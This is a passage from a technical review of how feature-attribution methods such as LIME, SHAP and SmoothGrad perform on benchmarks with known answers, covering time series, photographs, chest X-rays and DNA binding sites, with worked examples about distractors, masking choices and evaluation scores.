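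Huang and colleagues interpret this stability as robustness. Another explanation is that ShapeX learns the shapelets from the recordings and their class labels, so it may find the heartbeat's spike whatever the classifier does. One of their experiments supports this. When they used the map of shapelet matches as the explanation, without computing Shapley values for segments, the precision-recall score fell only from 0.723 to 0.698, though recall fell much more, from 0.696 to 0.385. Like the edge filters that did well on the tetromino images, a map of shapelet matches can agree with the answer key without revealing much about the model.

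### Hiding stretches of a series

To apply LIME or SHAP to a time series, the user has to decide what counts as a part. Single readings are a poor choice for long series, because there are too many of them and because changing one breaks its connection to its neighbours. Most adaptations therefore hide stretches of the series and replace each reading $X_t$ by

$$X_t'=M_tX_t+(1-M_t)B_t,$$

where $M_t$ is 1 if the reading is kept and 0 if it is hidden, and $B_t$ is the replacement value. The replacement can be zero, the mean, noise or a stretch from another series.

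Several programs offer more elaborate ways to divide a signal. With timeXplain, SHAP can hide bands of frequency as well as stretches of time. LIMESegment cuts the series where it detects a change in character instead of at fixed intervals. TF-LIME divides the signal by both time and frequency. Hiding frequencies could help with an overlapping distractor, such as a slow drift on top of a fast pattern, because the two occupy different bands. It can't separate a near-complete distractor from the pattern it copies, since both contain much the same frequencies.

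Shapley methods for time series mostly use segments of equal length, as Huang and colleagues note, and a boundary can then cut a pattern in two or join part of it to something unrelated. The usual way to get a score for a single reading is to divide the segment's Shapley value $\phi_i$ evenly among its $|E_i|$ readings:

$$R_t=\frac{|\phi_i|}{|E_i|}.$$

The running example shows how harmful a badly placed segment boundary can be. We place the eight slots in time order, with A before B, and add two unused slots at each end. Three segments of four slots then contain two unused slots and A1–A2; A3–A4 and B1–B2; and B3–B4 and two unused slots. The table compares these shifted segments with segments that match A and B exactly and with single slots. It uses the sum of the two positions as the rule, and the values are calculations, not published measurements.

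| What SHAP hides | Hidden slots become | Share of attribution on A |
|---|---|---|
| Single slots | empty | 1.00 |
| A and B as whole segments | empty | 1.00 |
| Shifted segments | empty | 0.50 |
| Single slots | a pulse, half of the time | 0.70 |
| A and B as whole segments | a pulse, half of the time | 0.94 |
| Shifted segments | a pulse, half of the time | 0.43 |

When the slots of removed segments are emptied, the pattern is complete only if SHAP keeps both segments that contain part of A, so each scores ½. Half of that credit goes to slots outside A, including two of the distractor's pulses. LIME divides the credit the same way. When the slots are filled at random instead, the middle segment scores 0.56 and the segment with the rest of A scores 0.47, so half of the highest-ranked segment is distractor.

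Segments that match the positions help in the random case because the distractor's positive and negative scores cancel, so B as a whole scores only −0.0625. But the explanation then no longer shows that B4 is the slot that matters in B. Segments that are too long can also hide this. If A and B fell into one segment, all eight slots would get the same score.

These results suggest cutting the series where its patterns begin and end, as ShapeX is designed to do. In an experiment on two real datasets, replacing its segments with equal-length ones made the explanations worse. But finding the right boundaries requires some knowledge of the patterns in advance. A near-complete distractor would also match a learned shapelet almost as well as the pattern does, though this is harmless as long as the two end up in separate segments.

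The replacement value can distort the scores even when the segment boundaries are right. ShapeX replaces a hidden segment with a straight line between its ends to avoid sudden jumps. If the segment is itself a straight rise, like an idealised segment in SeqComb, the line reproduces it exactly. Hiding the segment then leaves the signal unchanged, so it scores zero even though it is decisive. Replacing noisy stretches with their mean creates the opposite problem when the pattern is a calm stretch, because each replacement adds another one.

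How unnatural a replacement looks also varies between datasets. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original data, a measure of distance where lower is closer. On univariate SeqComb, it is 0.399 for zero and 0.325 for the mean, a modest improvement. On FreqShapes the two are practically equal, at 0.144 and 0.147.

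*Time to Focus* (2022), an older comparison of attribution methods on time series, found that LIME and Shapley value sampling produced smoother maps than gradient methods, and people tend to find smoother maps easier to read. It also randomized the weights in individual layers of the classifiers. LIME's maps then collapsed completely, as they should, since an explanation of a model ought to change when the model does. The comparison also found KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling nearly impossible to use in real time because they need so much computation.

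### Weak features among irrelevant ones

Distractors can mislead an attribution method without resembling the pattern if there are enough of them. *ChaosMining* (2024) uses symbolic functions, images and audio to test whether attribution methods can identify the predictive features when most of the input is irrelevant noise. It treats each result as specific to one combination of model, attribution method and type of noise.

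As with the image classifiers, a low score here may reflect what the model has learned. For example, a linear model could be trained on 1,000 examples with one feature whose true weight is 0.05 and 100 irrelevant features. If the features and the output noise all have a variance of 1, each estimated weight is off by about 0.03. The largest error among the 100 irrelevant features will typically be about 0.09, which is greater than the real feature's weight. SmoothGrad would return the estimated weights exactly, and an irrelevant feature would rank first because the model relies on it.

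With 10,000 examples, the largest error shrinks to about 0.03 and the real feature usually ranks highest. Discarding irrelevant features also helps, and *ChaosMining* proposes an extension of recursive feature elimination, a procedure that repeatedly removes the lowest-ranked features and retrains the model.

*XTSC-Bench* (2023), another collection of test data, varies the background and the share of informative readings. Its 60 univariate datasets have series of 50 readings, and the background may be plain noise or a regular wave. When informative readings make up less than 5% of a series, there are at most two of them. An explainer that hides five consecutive readings at a time could then identify the right stretch and still assign most of the importance to irrelevant readings.

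### When the grades disagree

When the correct locations of the important features are unknown, researchers often evaluate explanations with deletion tests. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared the results of this kind of test with the correct locations in synthetic data. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not LIME, SmoothGrad or SHAP.

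Each series has 150 readings of Gaussian noise with one feature added at a random place. The feature is a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a gradual rise. In four of the datasets, the classes differ only in the feature's strength, which is 1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1. In the other four, they differ only in its length, which is 30 readings for class 0 and 60 for class 1. Unusually, the pattern of class 0 is therefore a weaker or shorter version of the pattern of class 1. No series contains both patterns, so the noise is the only distractor.

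For the ground-truth grade, Baer and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted so that random scores get 0 and perfect scores get 1:

$$\text{adjusted area}=\frac{\text{area}-P/N}{1-P/N},$$

where $P$ of the $N$ readings belong to the feature. The adjustment matters when lengths differ. An area of 0.6 becomes 0.50 for a feature that covers 20% of the series and 0.33 for one that covers 40%.

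The other grade is called the degradation score. It replaces readings one at a time, once in order from the most to the least relevant and once in the opposite order, and averages the difference in the model's confidence:

$$DS=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\left(p^{\text{least first}}_i-p^{\text{most first}}_i\right).$$

A good explanation should get a positive score, because replacing the important readings first should do more harm. In each series, the test replaced as many readings as the feature was long.

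The ground-truth grade was higher for class 1, which has the stronger or longer feature, in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The table shows this contrast for sine waves of different strength and the ResNet classifier, with zero as the replacement.

| Method | Location, weak wave | Location, strong wave | Degradation, weak wave | Degradation, strong wave |
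|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.043 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |

All three methods explain the strong wave better when judged by location, but the weak wave better when judged by degradation. Integrated Gradients even appears slightly worse than an uninformative explanation on the strong wave when judged by degradation. The correlation between the two scores for individual series ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29 across all datasets and classes.

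Such a gap could arise if the classifier has a default class, meaning that it tends to assign altered series to one class, say class 1. Replacing the relevant readings in a class 0 series then steadily lowers the classifier's confidence, while replacing irrelevant readings has no effect. If confidence falls from 1 to 0, for example, the degradation score is 0.5. For a class 1 series, confidence stays high whichever readings are replaced, so even a perfect explanation scores 0. Experimenters could check for a default class by giving the classifier series made entirely of replacement values.

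The ground-truth grade also treats the classes unequally. A classifier can tell a feature of 30 readings from one of 60 partly by the 30 readings after the shorter one has stopped. Those readings are evidence for class 0, just as B4 is evidence against a complete position, but the answer key for the shorter feature leaves them out. When the classes differ in the strength of the feature, Integrated Gradients has an advantage on the stronger one because it multiplies slopes by the size of the readings.

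Baer and colleagues conclude from scores against the ground truth that attribution methods work better for one class than the other. That may be true, but the scores would also differ if the ground truth covered the evidence for one class more fully.

They acknowledge that a network may legitimately rely on only part of the feature. For raised levels, they suggest that the methods mark the places where the level changes, not the stretch in between. The grading would penalise that heavily. A method that marks five readings at each end of a 60-reading feature and ranks all the others at random gets an adjusted area of about 0.27. Several of the scores for raised levels were below zero, so the methods must also have ranked some background readings too high or the interior too low.

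The data may also contain a shortcut. All the series were standardised, and if this was done separately for each series, a strong feature would shrink everything else in its series. With the sine waves, the background noise would then have a standard deviation of 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A network could classify about nine in ten series correctly from the noise level alone, and an explanation that marked the background would be scored as wrong even though it correctly showed what the network used. Both classifiers got at least 99.7% of these series right, so they can't have relied only on the noise level.

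Good localisation didn't require an accurate classifier. The highest adjusted area in the study, 0.750, came from the plain gradient on the least accurate classifier, which got 72% of its test series right.

### Searching for sets instead of ranking readings

Some newer methods search for sufficient or necessary sets of readings instead of ranking them. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) proposes TimePNS, which looks for explanations of time series that are both sufficient and necessary, and removes readings that are predictive but unnecessary. The paper's synthetic test data include the multivariate SeqComb.

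A simple model of SeqComb shows why the two requirements lead to different sets. Suppose each segment has 20 readings and the classifier detects a rise whenever at least five of the rise's readings are visible. It predicts "two rises" only if it detects both.

| Requirement | Smallest set | Number of sets that small |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 5 readings from each segment, 10 in total | about 240 million |
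| Necessary | 16 readings from either segment | 9,690 |
| Both | 16 from one segment and 5 from the other, 21 in total | about 150 million |

The smallest sufficient set shows that the class depends on two segments, but it contains only 10 of the 40 readings in the answer key. The smallest necessary set lies in one segment, so it does not show that the other matters. The smallest set that is both sufficient and necessary includes readings from both segments, but it covers them unequally, and nothing in the model explains the difference. In all three cases, many sets tie for smallest, so a second search might return a different one.

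Searching over whole segments instead of single readings removes most of this ambiguity. The two segments together are then the only sufficient set, and either one alone is a smallest necessary set. This works only if the candidate segments include the right ones.

A search for the smallest sufficient set is attractive when a distractor is nearly complete, because its answer can't assign small amounts of credit. In the running example, with emptied slots, the search would return exactly A, though the set wouldn't show how close B came to being complete.

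### Building the missing test

Baer's package xaitimesynth makes it much easier to build a direct test. Before then, researchers mostly wrote their own generators for each study. The package adds a background to a feature, records where the feature is and grades attribution scores against that record. Backgrounds include several kinds of noise, random walks, seasonal waves and trends. Users can add their own generators, and any generator can serve as either background or feature. The package doesn't compute explanations, so users must compute them with LIME, SmoothGrad or SHAP in another program.

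Distractors are possible because any generator can serve as background. An experimenter could give every positive series a complete group of four pulses as the feature and a copy with one pulse missing as part of the background. Each negative series would contain two incomplete copies. The answer key would mark only the complete group. The missing pulse should vary from copy to copy, because if it is always the fourth, the first three carry no information.

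This design still has a shortcut, since positive series contain seven pulses and negative ones six. Standardising each series separately would make the shortcut worse. In a series of 100 readings without noise, a pulse would have a height of 3.6 in a positive series and 4.0 in a negative one, so a network could identify the class from the height of any single pulse, including one in the distractor.

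Stray pulses can be scattered over the series of both classes, with each series receiving between zero and nine, every number equally likely and none of the pulses completing a copy. Counting pulses would then give the right class only 55% of the time. This method is better than adding one stray pulse to every negative series, which would equalise the totals but make the stray pulse itself a clue. A network with much higher accuracy than 55% must have learned something besides the number of pulses, and removing or adding single pulses would show whether it had learned to detect the complete group.

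## Tests on real images and DNA with known answers

A method that fails on artificial shapes might still work on photographs or other real data. To test this, experimenters have obtained reference answers by editing the data, rewiring the network or using laboratory measurements. These answers differ in how well they match what the network uses.

### Making a network rely on an inserted mark

Putting a clue into an image doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. In a 2020 test, Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and argued that a correct explanation should mark only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data. The network was highly accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone or both, so it could have relied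 on either.

Their solution is to make the original content useless for predicting the label. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one, so a network that uses only the original content can't have an expected accuracy above $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, that is no better than guessing. The experimenters then alter part of every image that ends up with the positive label. Each test set has 200 images, and the probability of getting at least 95% of them right by guessing is less than 1 in $10^{43}$, so a network that accurate must be using the alteration.

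The images showed birds from pairs of similar species, such as common terns and Forster's terns. The alteration was a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of total absolute attribution that fell inside the region the alteration could affect. They counted this region in unaltered images too, because a missing watermark is evidence for the negative class. Their known answers therefore included missing evidence, which most of the synthetic tests left out.

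The share should be close to 100% whatever the size of the region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside. Someone looking at the map might well notice such a region, but SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of alteration, which a real user wouldn't know in advance. LIME, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's later layers, did worse, and no method was consistently close to 100%.

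The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. LIME greys out patches of the image, which can hide a watermark but cannot add one.

Some of the attribution outside the region may be legitimate. A network can isolate a change in brightness by subtracting the brightness of the surroundings from that of the altered region. The surroundings then act as a suppressor variable, like the second sensor in the earlier example, and an explanation meant to be faithful to the model should assign them some importance. Zhou and colleagues argue that features outside the region matter little because the networks' error rate is at most 5%, but a low error rate doesn't rule out a suppressor, since using one reduces errors. This objection applies less to watermarks, because a network can recognise a watermark's shape without comparing brightness.

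SHAP's results were also clearest for watermarks. Its attribution to the watermark region rose consistently as the networks became more accurate during training, while the trends for other methods and alterations were weak or noisy. The attribution also rose as the watermark became more visible, which is less desirable because people most need help with clues they can't see themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also used Shapley's formula to divide a network's accuracy between the altered region and the rest of the image. For a perfect classifier, the region's share is at least $1.5-r$, or 0.7 when $r=0.8$. They were concerned that SHAP's attributions often fell outside this range. But this is a questionable standard for SHAP, which divides the output for one image, not the accuracy over a dataset. The Shapley axioms therefore don't require the two shares to agree.

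The study's closest equivalent to a near-complete distractor was a test on text. Zhou and colleagues changed every article in one half of a beer review to "a" or "the" according to the review's label, and changed the articles in the other half to "a" or "the" at random. The same word was therefore a clue to the label in one half and irrelevant in the other. When the clue was in the second half, the informative articles received 12.0% of the network's attention weights and the irrelevant ones 12.6%, although every network was over 97% accurate. Attention weights are part of a network's own computation, so this result doesn't transfer directly to LIME, SmoothGrad or SHAP, but the same reviews would make a good test for all three.

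### Image regions that cannot affect the output

An experimenter can also guarantee that a network does not use a region of an image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele designed a test called DiFull in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) that arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid. The network processes each photograph separately and has a separate final stage for each, so the class score for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three. The bottom right photograph is a distractor that an attribution method could wrongly highlight, because it shows the same class as the top left.

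The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, and an even spread would give 0.25. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly because the slope for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Hiding one patch at a time also worked well. Grad-CAM assigned attribution to both photographs of the same class because it averages gradients over the whole grid and so can't distinguish between them.

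RISE, which runs the model on randomly masked images, gave noisy maps for about half of the grids. It scores a pixel by the model's average output over the masks that leave that pixel visible. A disconnected pixel therefore gets roughly the average output over all masks rather than zero.

Rao and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, but their test design largely determines the results both methods would give. Exact Shapley values would be zero for a disconnected photograph because revealing it never changes the output. If LIME hides segments independently, the coefficients for segments in that photograph are zero on average, though a small sample leaves random errors. A segment that crosses a border would also assign credit to the wrong photograph. SmoothGrad would pass because the slopes it averages are all zero.

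DiFull is therefore an easy test for gradient methods to pass. When Rao and colleagues had an ordinary network process a whole grid of four photographs, each from a different class, the gradient methods put positive attribution outside the correct photograph almost as often as inside it. Some of the attribution outside may have been correct. In one grid with two kinds of dog, features of the lower dog affected the score for the upper one. The lower dog is a natural example of a distractor that shares parts with the pattern, but the network does use it.

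Much of the remaining attribution seems to have been noise. Blurring each map over neighbouring pixels moved most of Integrated Gradients' attribution into the correct photograph. For gradient × input, blurring helped on VGG11 but failed on ResNet18 and on VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers.

### What replaces a hidden part of a photograph

In photographs, it is hard to find a replacement value that removes the hidden content without adding something new. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) removed the bird from each of 1,000 photographs in four ways and checked how often a classifier still named the right species.

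| What replaces the bird | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the original photograph | 92.3% |
| A blurred version of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Background generated by an inpainter | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

An inpainter is a neural network that fills a gap to match its surroundings. The bird's outline survives blurring and greying, which explains why the classifier could still recognise many species. Agarwal and Nguyen say that blurred or greyed birds remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but greyed birds are only 1.5 times as recognisable. Random noise removed even more information than inpainting but made the image look very unnatural. Recognition should not necessarily fall to zero when the bird is removed, since the habitat may be a legitimate clue to the species.

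Unnatural replacements can also cause errors in the opposite direction. A classifier was 83% confident that one photograph showed a freight car. Its confidence fell to 0.3% when LIME greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible. Such a drop would increase the importance LIME assigns to the background. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 of LIME's altered images in *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, the supplement to their paper, and found that the classifier disproportionately labelled them "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze". With inpainted images, the labels were spread almost evenly.

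Inpainting also made LIME more stable. The rank correlation between maps from different random seeds rose from 0.57 to 0.67 with 50 segments per image, and from 0.16 to 0.38 with 150. But a stable map can still be wrong, and Agarwal and Nguyen judged accuracy mainly by whether the map fitted a box around the object and how the classifier's output changed after deletions. Neither measure establishes which pixels the network used.

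Inpainters also make mistakes. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and used an inpainter to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there. Near-complete distractors would make similar mistakes likely. In the eight-slot signal, an inpainter that had learned to complete groups of four would restore any single pulse hidden in A, the pattern. It would also add the missing pulse when the explainer hid B4, the distractor's empty slot. Hiding one slot at a time would then give the same scores as the earlier case where every hidden slot became a pulse, so the pattern would disappear from the explanation even though the replacements look natural.

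Even the choice of plain colour used to hide segments can change LIME's explanation. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, examined a photograph that a classifier had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% confidence. They hid all but the most important of its eleven segments. Filling each hidden segment with its own average colour left the confidence at 77%, while filling them all with black reduced it to 9% and made "Siberian husky" the most likely class. LIME ranked the same two segments highest for "Eskimo dog" with both fills, but in reverse order, even though it hid the same combinations of segments each time.

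Filling a segment with its average colour hides little if the segment is already uniform, as small segments tend to be, and the borders between segments preserve the outlines of objects. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared several colours and segment sizes and found that the average colour behaved differently from all the others and that its effect depended on segment size. The paper recommends against using the average colour. That advice is sound when the aim is to remove information, but a larger change in the output doesn't prove that black is better, since the network may be reacting to the black patches themselves.

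Sokol and Flach also question the example in which Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier relied on the snow behind the dog. Snow replaced by its average colour still looks like snow, so the replacement doesn't fully hide it. Incomplete hiding would normally make the snow seem less important than it is, which is a good reason to distrust a low score for snow but a weaker reason to distrust a high one.

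### Training a network to ignore the distractor

Instead of searching for a better replacement, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, change the network so that it tolerates a plain one. They first define what an explanation should find. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 for some features of the input $x$ and 0 for the rest. The features marked 1 are the signal if

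$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x\odot m),\qquad p\bigl(y\mid x\odot(1-m)\bigr)=p(y),$$

and no smaller mask satisfies both conditions. In other words, the signal predicts the class $y$ as well as the whole input does, and what remains, the distractor, contains no information about the class. They call this the signal-distractor decomposition.

For the eight-slot signal, this definition gives the same answer as the earlier one based on association with the class. When coin flips fill the slots, every selection of B's slots changes the probability of the positive class, so the signal consists of all eight slots. If every recording has the same incomplete group in B, the signal consists of only A's four slots.

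A suppressor variable counts as signal under this definition. In the two-sensor example, both sensors together predict the class better than the first alone, so the first condition requires the second sensor as well. Bhalla and colleagues' definition therefore contradicts their statement that a feature without information about the label can't help to predict it.

To find the signal, Bhalla and colleagues search for a smallest sufficient set, the smallest set of pixels that keeps the output nearly unchanged when the other pixels take values from a chosen distribution $Q$, such as a uniform colour. If the network reacts to the colour itself, the search has to keep extra pixels to compensate. They therefore define a network as robust to $Q$ if no other replacement distribution would give smaller sets on average. They prove that the search finds exactly the signal if the network is robust to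 $Q$ and predicts the class as well as possible, and if the signal isn't redundant. A signal isn't redundant if the smallest mask satisfying the first equation is also the smallest satisfying both. The coin-flip signal is redundant because A's four slots satisfy the first equation, but satisfying both equations requires all eight.

Their training procedure, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), starts from an ordinary trained network and alternates between two steps:

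1. Shrink the mask for each image while keeping the output for the masked image close to the output for the full one.
2. Adjust the network so that masked and full images give similar outputs, while its predictions stay close to those of the original network.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on two image sets with known answers. Hard MNIST images show a large handwritten digit on a coloured background, with patches of noise and small digits as distractors. The other set contains chest X-rays, with a barely visible patch of noise in every image of the "normal" class. When the researchers moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which confirms that the network relied on the patch.

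If the correct region has $n$ pixels, the score is the number of pixels that are both in that region and among the $n$ highest-scoring pixels, divided by the number in either set. A score of 0.46 means that about 63% of the correct pixels are among the $n$ highest-scoring ones.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad, which adds gradients from inner layers | 0.389 | 0.528 |
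| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

The X-ray result is strong evidence against SmoothGrad and SHAP as used here, because the network demonstrably depended on the patch and both methods almost entirely missed it. SHAP's scores may partly reflect the difficulty of estimating Shapley values for so many pixels, but using larger features didn't make its maps look any less random. On Hard MNIST, the score doesn't distinguish attribution on the small look-alike digits from attribution on the background, so it can't show how strongly those digits affected each method.

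DiET's advantage is harder to interpret because it explains the adjusted network, while the other methods explain the original. The two networks agree on at least 99.5% of predictions, but networks can make the same predictions for different reasons. For example, Bhalla and colleagues trained networks to classify just as accurately while concentrating their gradients in the top left corner. SmoothGrad's score then fell to 0.158 on Hard MNIST and zero on the X-rays, while DiET still scored 0.454 and 0.631.

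### Finding binding sites in DNA

Genomics researchers often use attribution maps to propose where a protein attaches to DNA. Transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, recognise short DNA sequences called motifs. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, June 2026) used a language model to survey 3,575 studies that interpreted machine-learning models in genomics. The survey found that 86% used only one explanation method and that nearly half checked the results by eye.

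They then trained three DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to recognise sequences bound by each of five transcription factors. A database of experimentally supported binding sites provided the correct positions for more than 88,000 sequences. They tested five explanation methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, in silico mutagenesis and the Categorical Jacobian. DeepLIFT compares internal activations with those for a reference input. In silico mutagenesis changes single letters of the sequence, and the Categorical Jacobian measures how a change at one position affects the model's predictions at the others. The test did not include SmoothGrad or SHAP, although DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

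For a motif of length $L$, the researchers took the stretch of $L$ letters with the highest total attribution and measured how much of it overlapped the known site. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The table gives the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Protein | Reason for including it | Model accuracy | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
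| CTCF | strong, long motif | 0.950 | median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | intended as another easy case | 0.885 | medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | short, variable motif | 0.941 | medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | prefers regions rich in G and C | 0.872 | close to 0 |
| TBP | prefers regions rich in A and T | 0.853 | close to 0 |

Guessing would produce an overlap near zero. For a site of 20 letters in a sequence of 200, about 78% of randomly placed windows would miss the site completely. The moderate success on CTCF also needs a baseline, because every sequence is centred on the strongest binding signal. A rule that always chose the middle might do well without using the model, just as the edge filters found tetrominoes without using it.

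Model accuracy doesn't explain the differences. The model was almost as accurate on GATA1 as on CTCF, and about equally accurate on MAX and SP1, yet the overlap differed within both pairs. The methods also gave different results. Averaged over all models and proteins, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.37, for LIME and in silico mutagenesis.

DNA resembles a near-complete distractor test because short motifs have many partial copies. A random sequence of 200 letters, with A, C, G and T equally common, contains on average 0.1 perfect copies of a six-letter site and 1.7 copies with exactly one wrong letter, counting both strands. A model has to distinguish the real site from these near misses, and the earlier calculations show how SmoothGrad, or SHAP with random replacements, can credit a near miss that the model correctly rejects. Real binding is less clear-cut than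 the artificial rule because a protein may attach weakly to an imperfect copy, and surrounding sequences can help, so credit for a near miss isn't always wrong. The overlap score also doesn't record whether misplaced attribution fell on a near miss or somewhere else.

For SP1 and TBP, Zhou, Huang and Li think it more likely that the overall composition of the sequence misled the methods. They matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length. If the unbound sequences contain less G and C, a model can recognise many SP1 sequences just by counting these letters. An accurate explanation would then credit every G and C. The highest-scoring window would be the one with the most of them, which need not contain the binding site, so the methods would have scored near zero despite explaining the model correctly.

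The two explanations are hard to separate because a sequence's composition changes how many near misses it contains. If G and C make up 70% of the sequence, a six-letter site consisting only of these letters has on average about eight copies with one error, instead of 1.7. A deletion test doesn't separate the explanations either. For SP1 and TBP, the model's confidence hardly fell as the researchers masked the highest-ranked letters. This could mean that the evidence was spread over the whole sequence, that the model treated masked sequences as bound by default, or that the methods ranked the wrong letters first.

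The known sites show where proteins bind, but the model may not use them. Moving the patch checked the answer key in the X-ray experiment, and a similar check is possible here. Researchers could scramble the letters within a known site, which keeps the composition the same, and separately scramble the rest of the sequence, leaving the site intact. If only the first change lowers the output, the model depends on the site, and an explanation that misses it is wrong. If neither does, the model may be relying on letter counts, and the problem is in the model or its training data. A biologist looking for the site would be misled in both cases, but a better explanation method would help only in the first.
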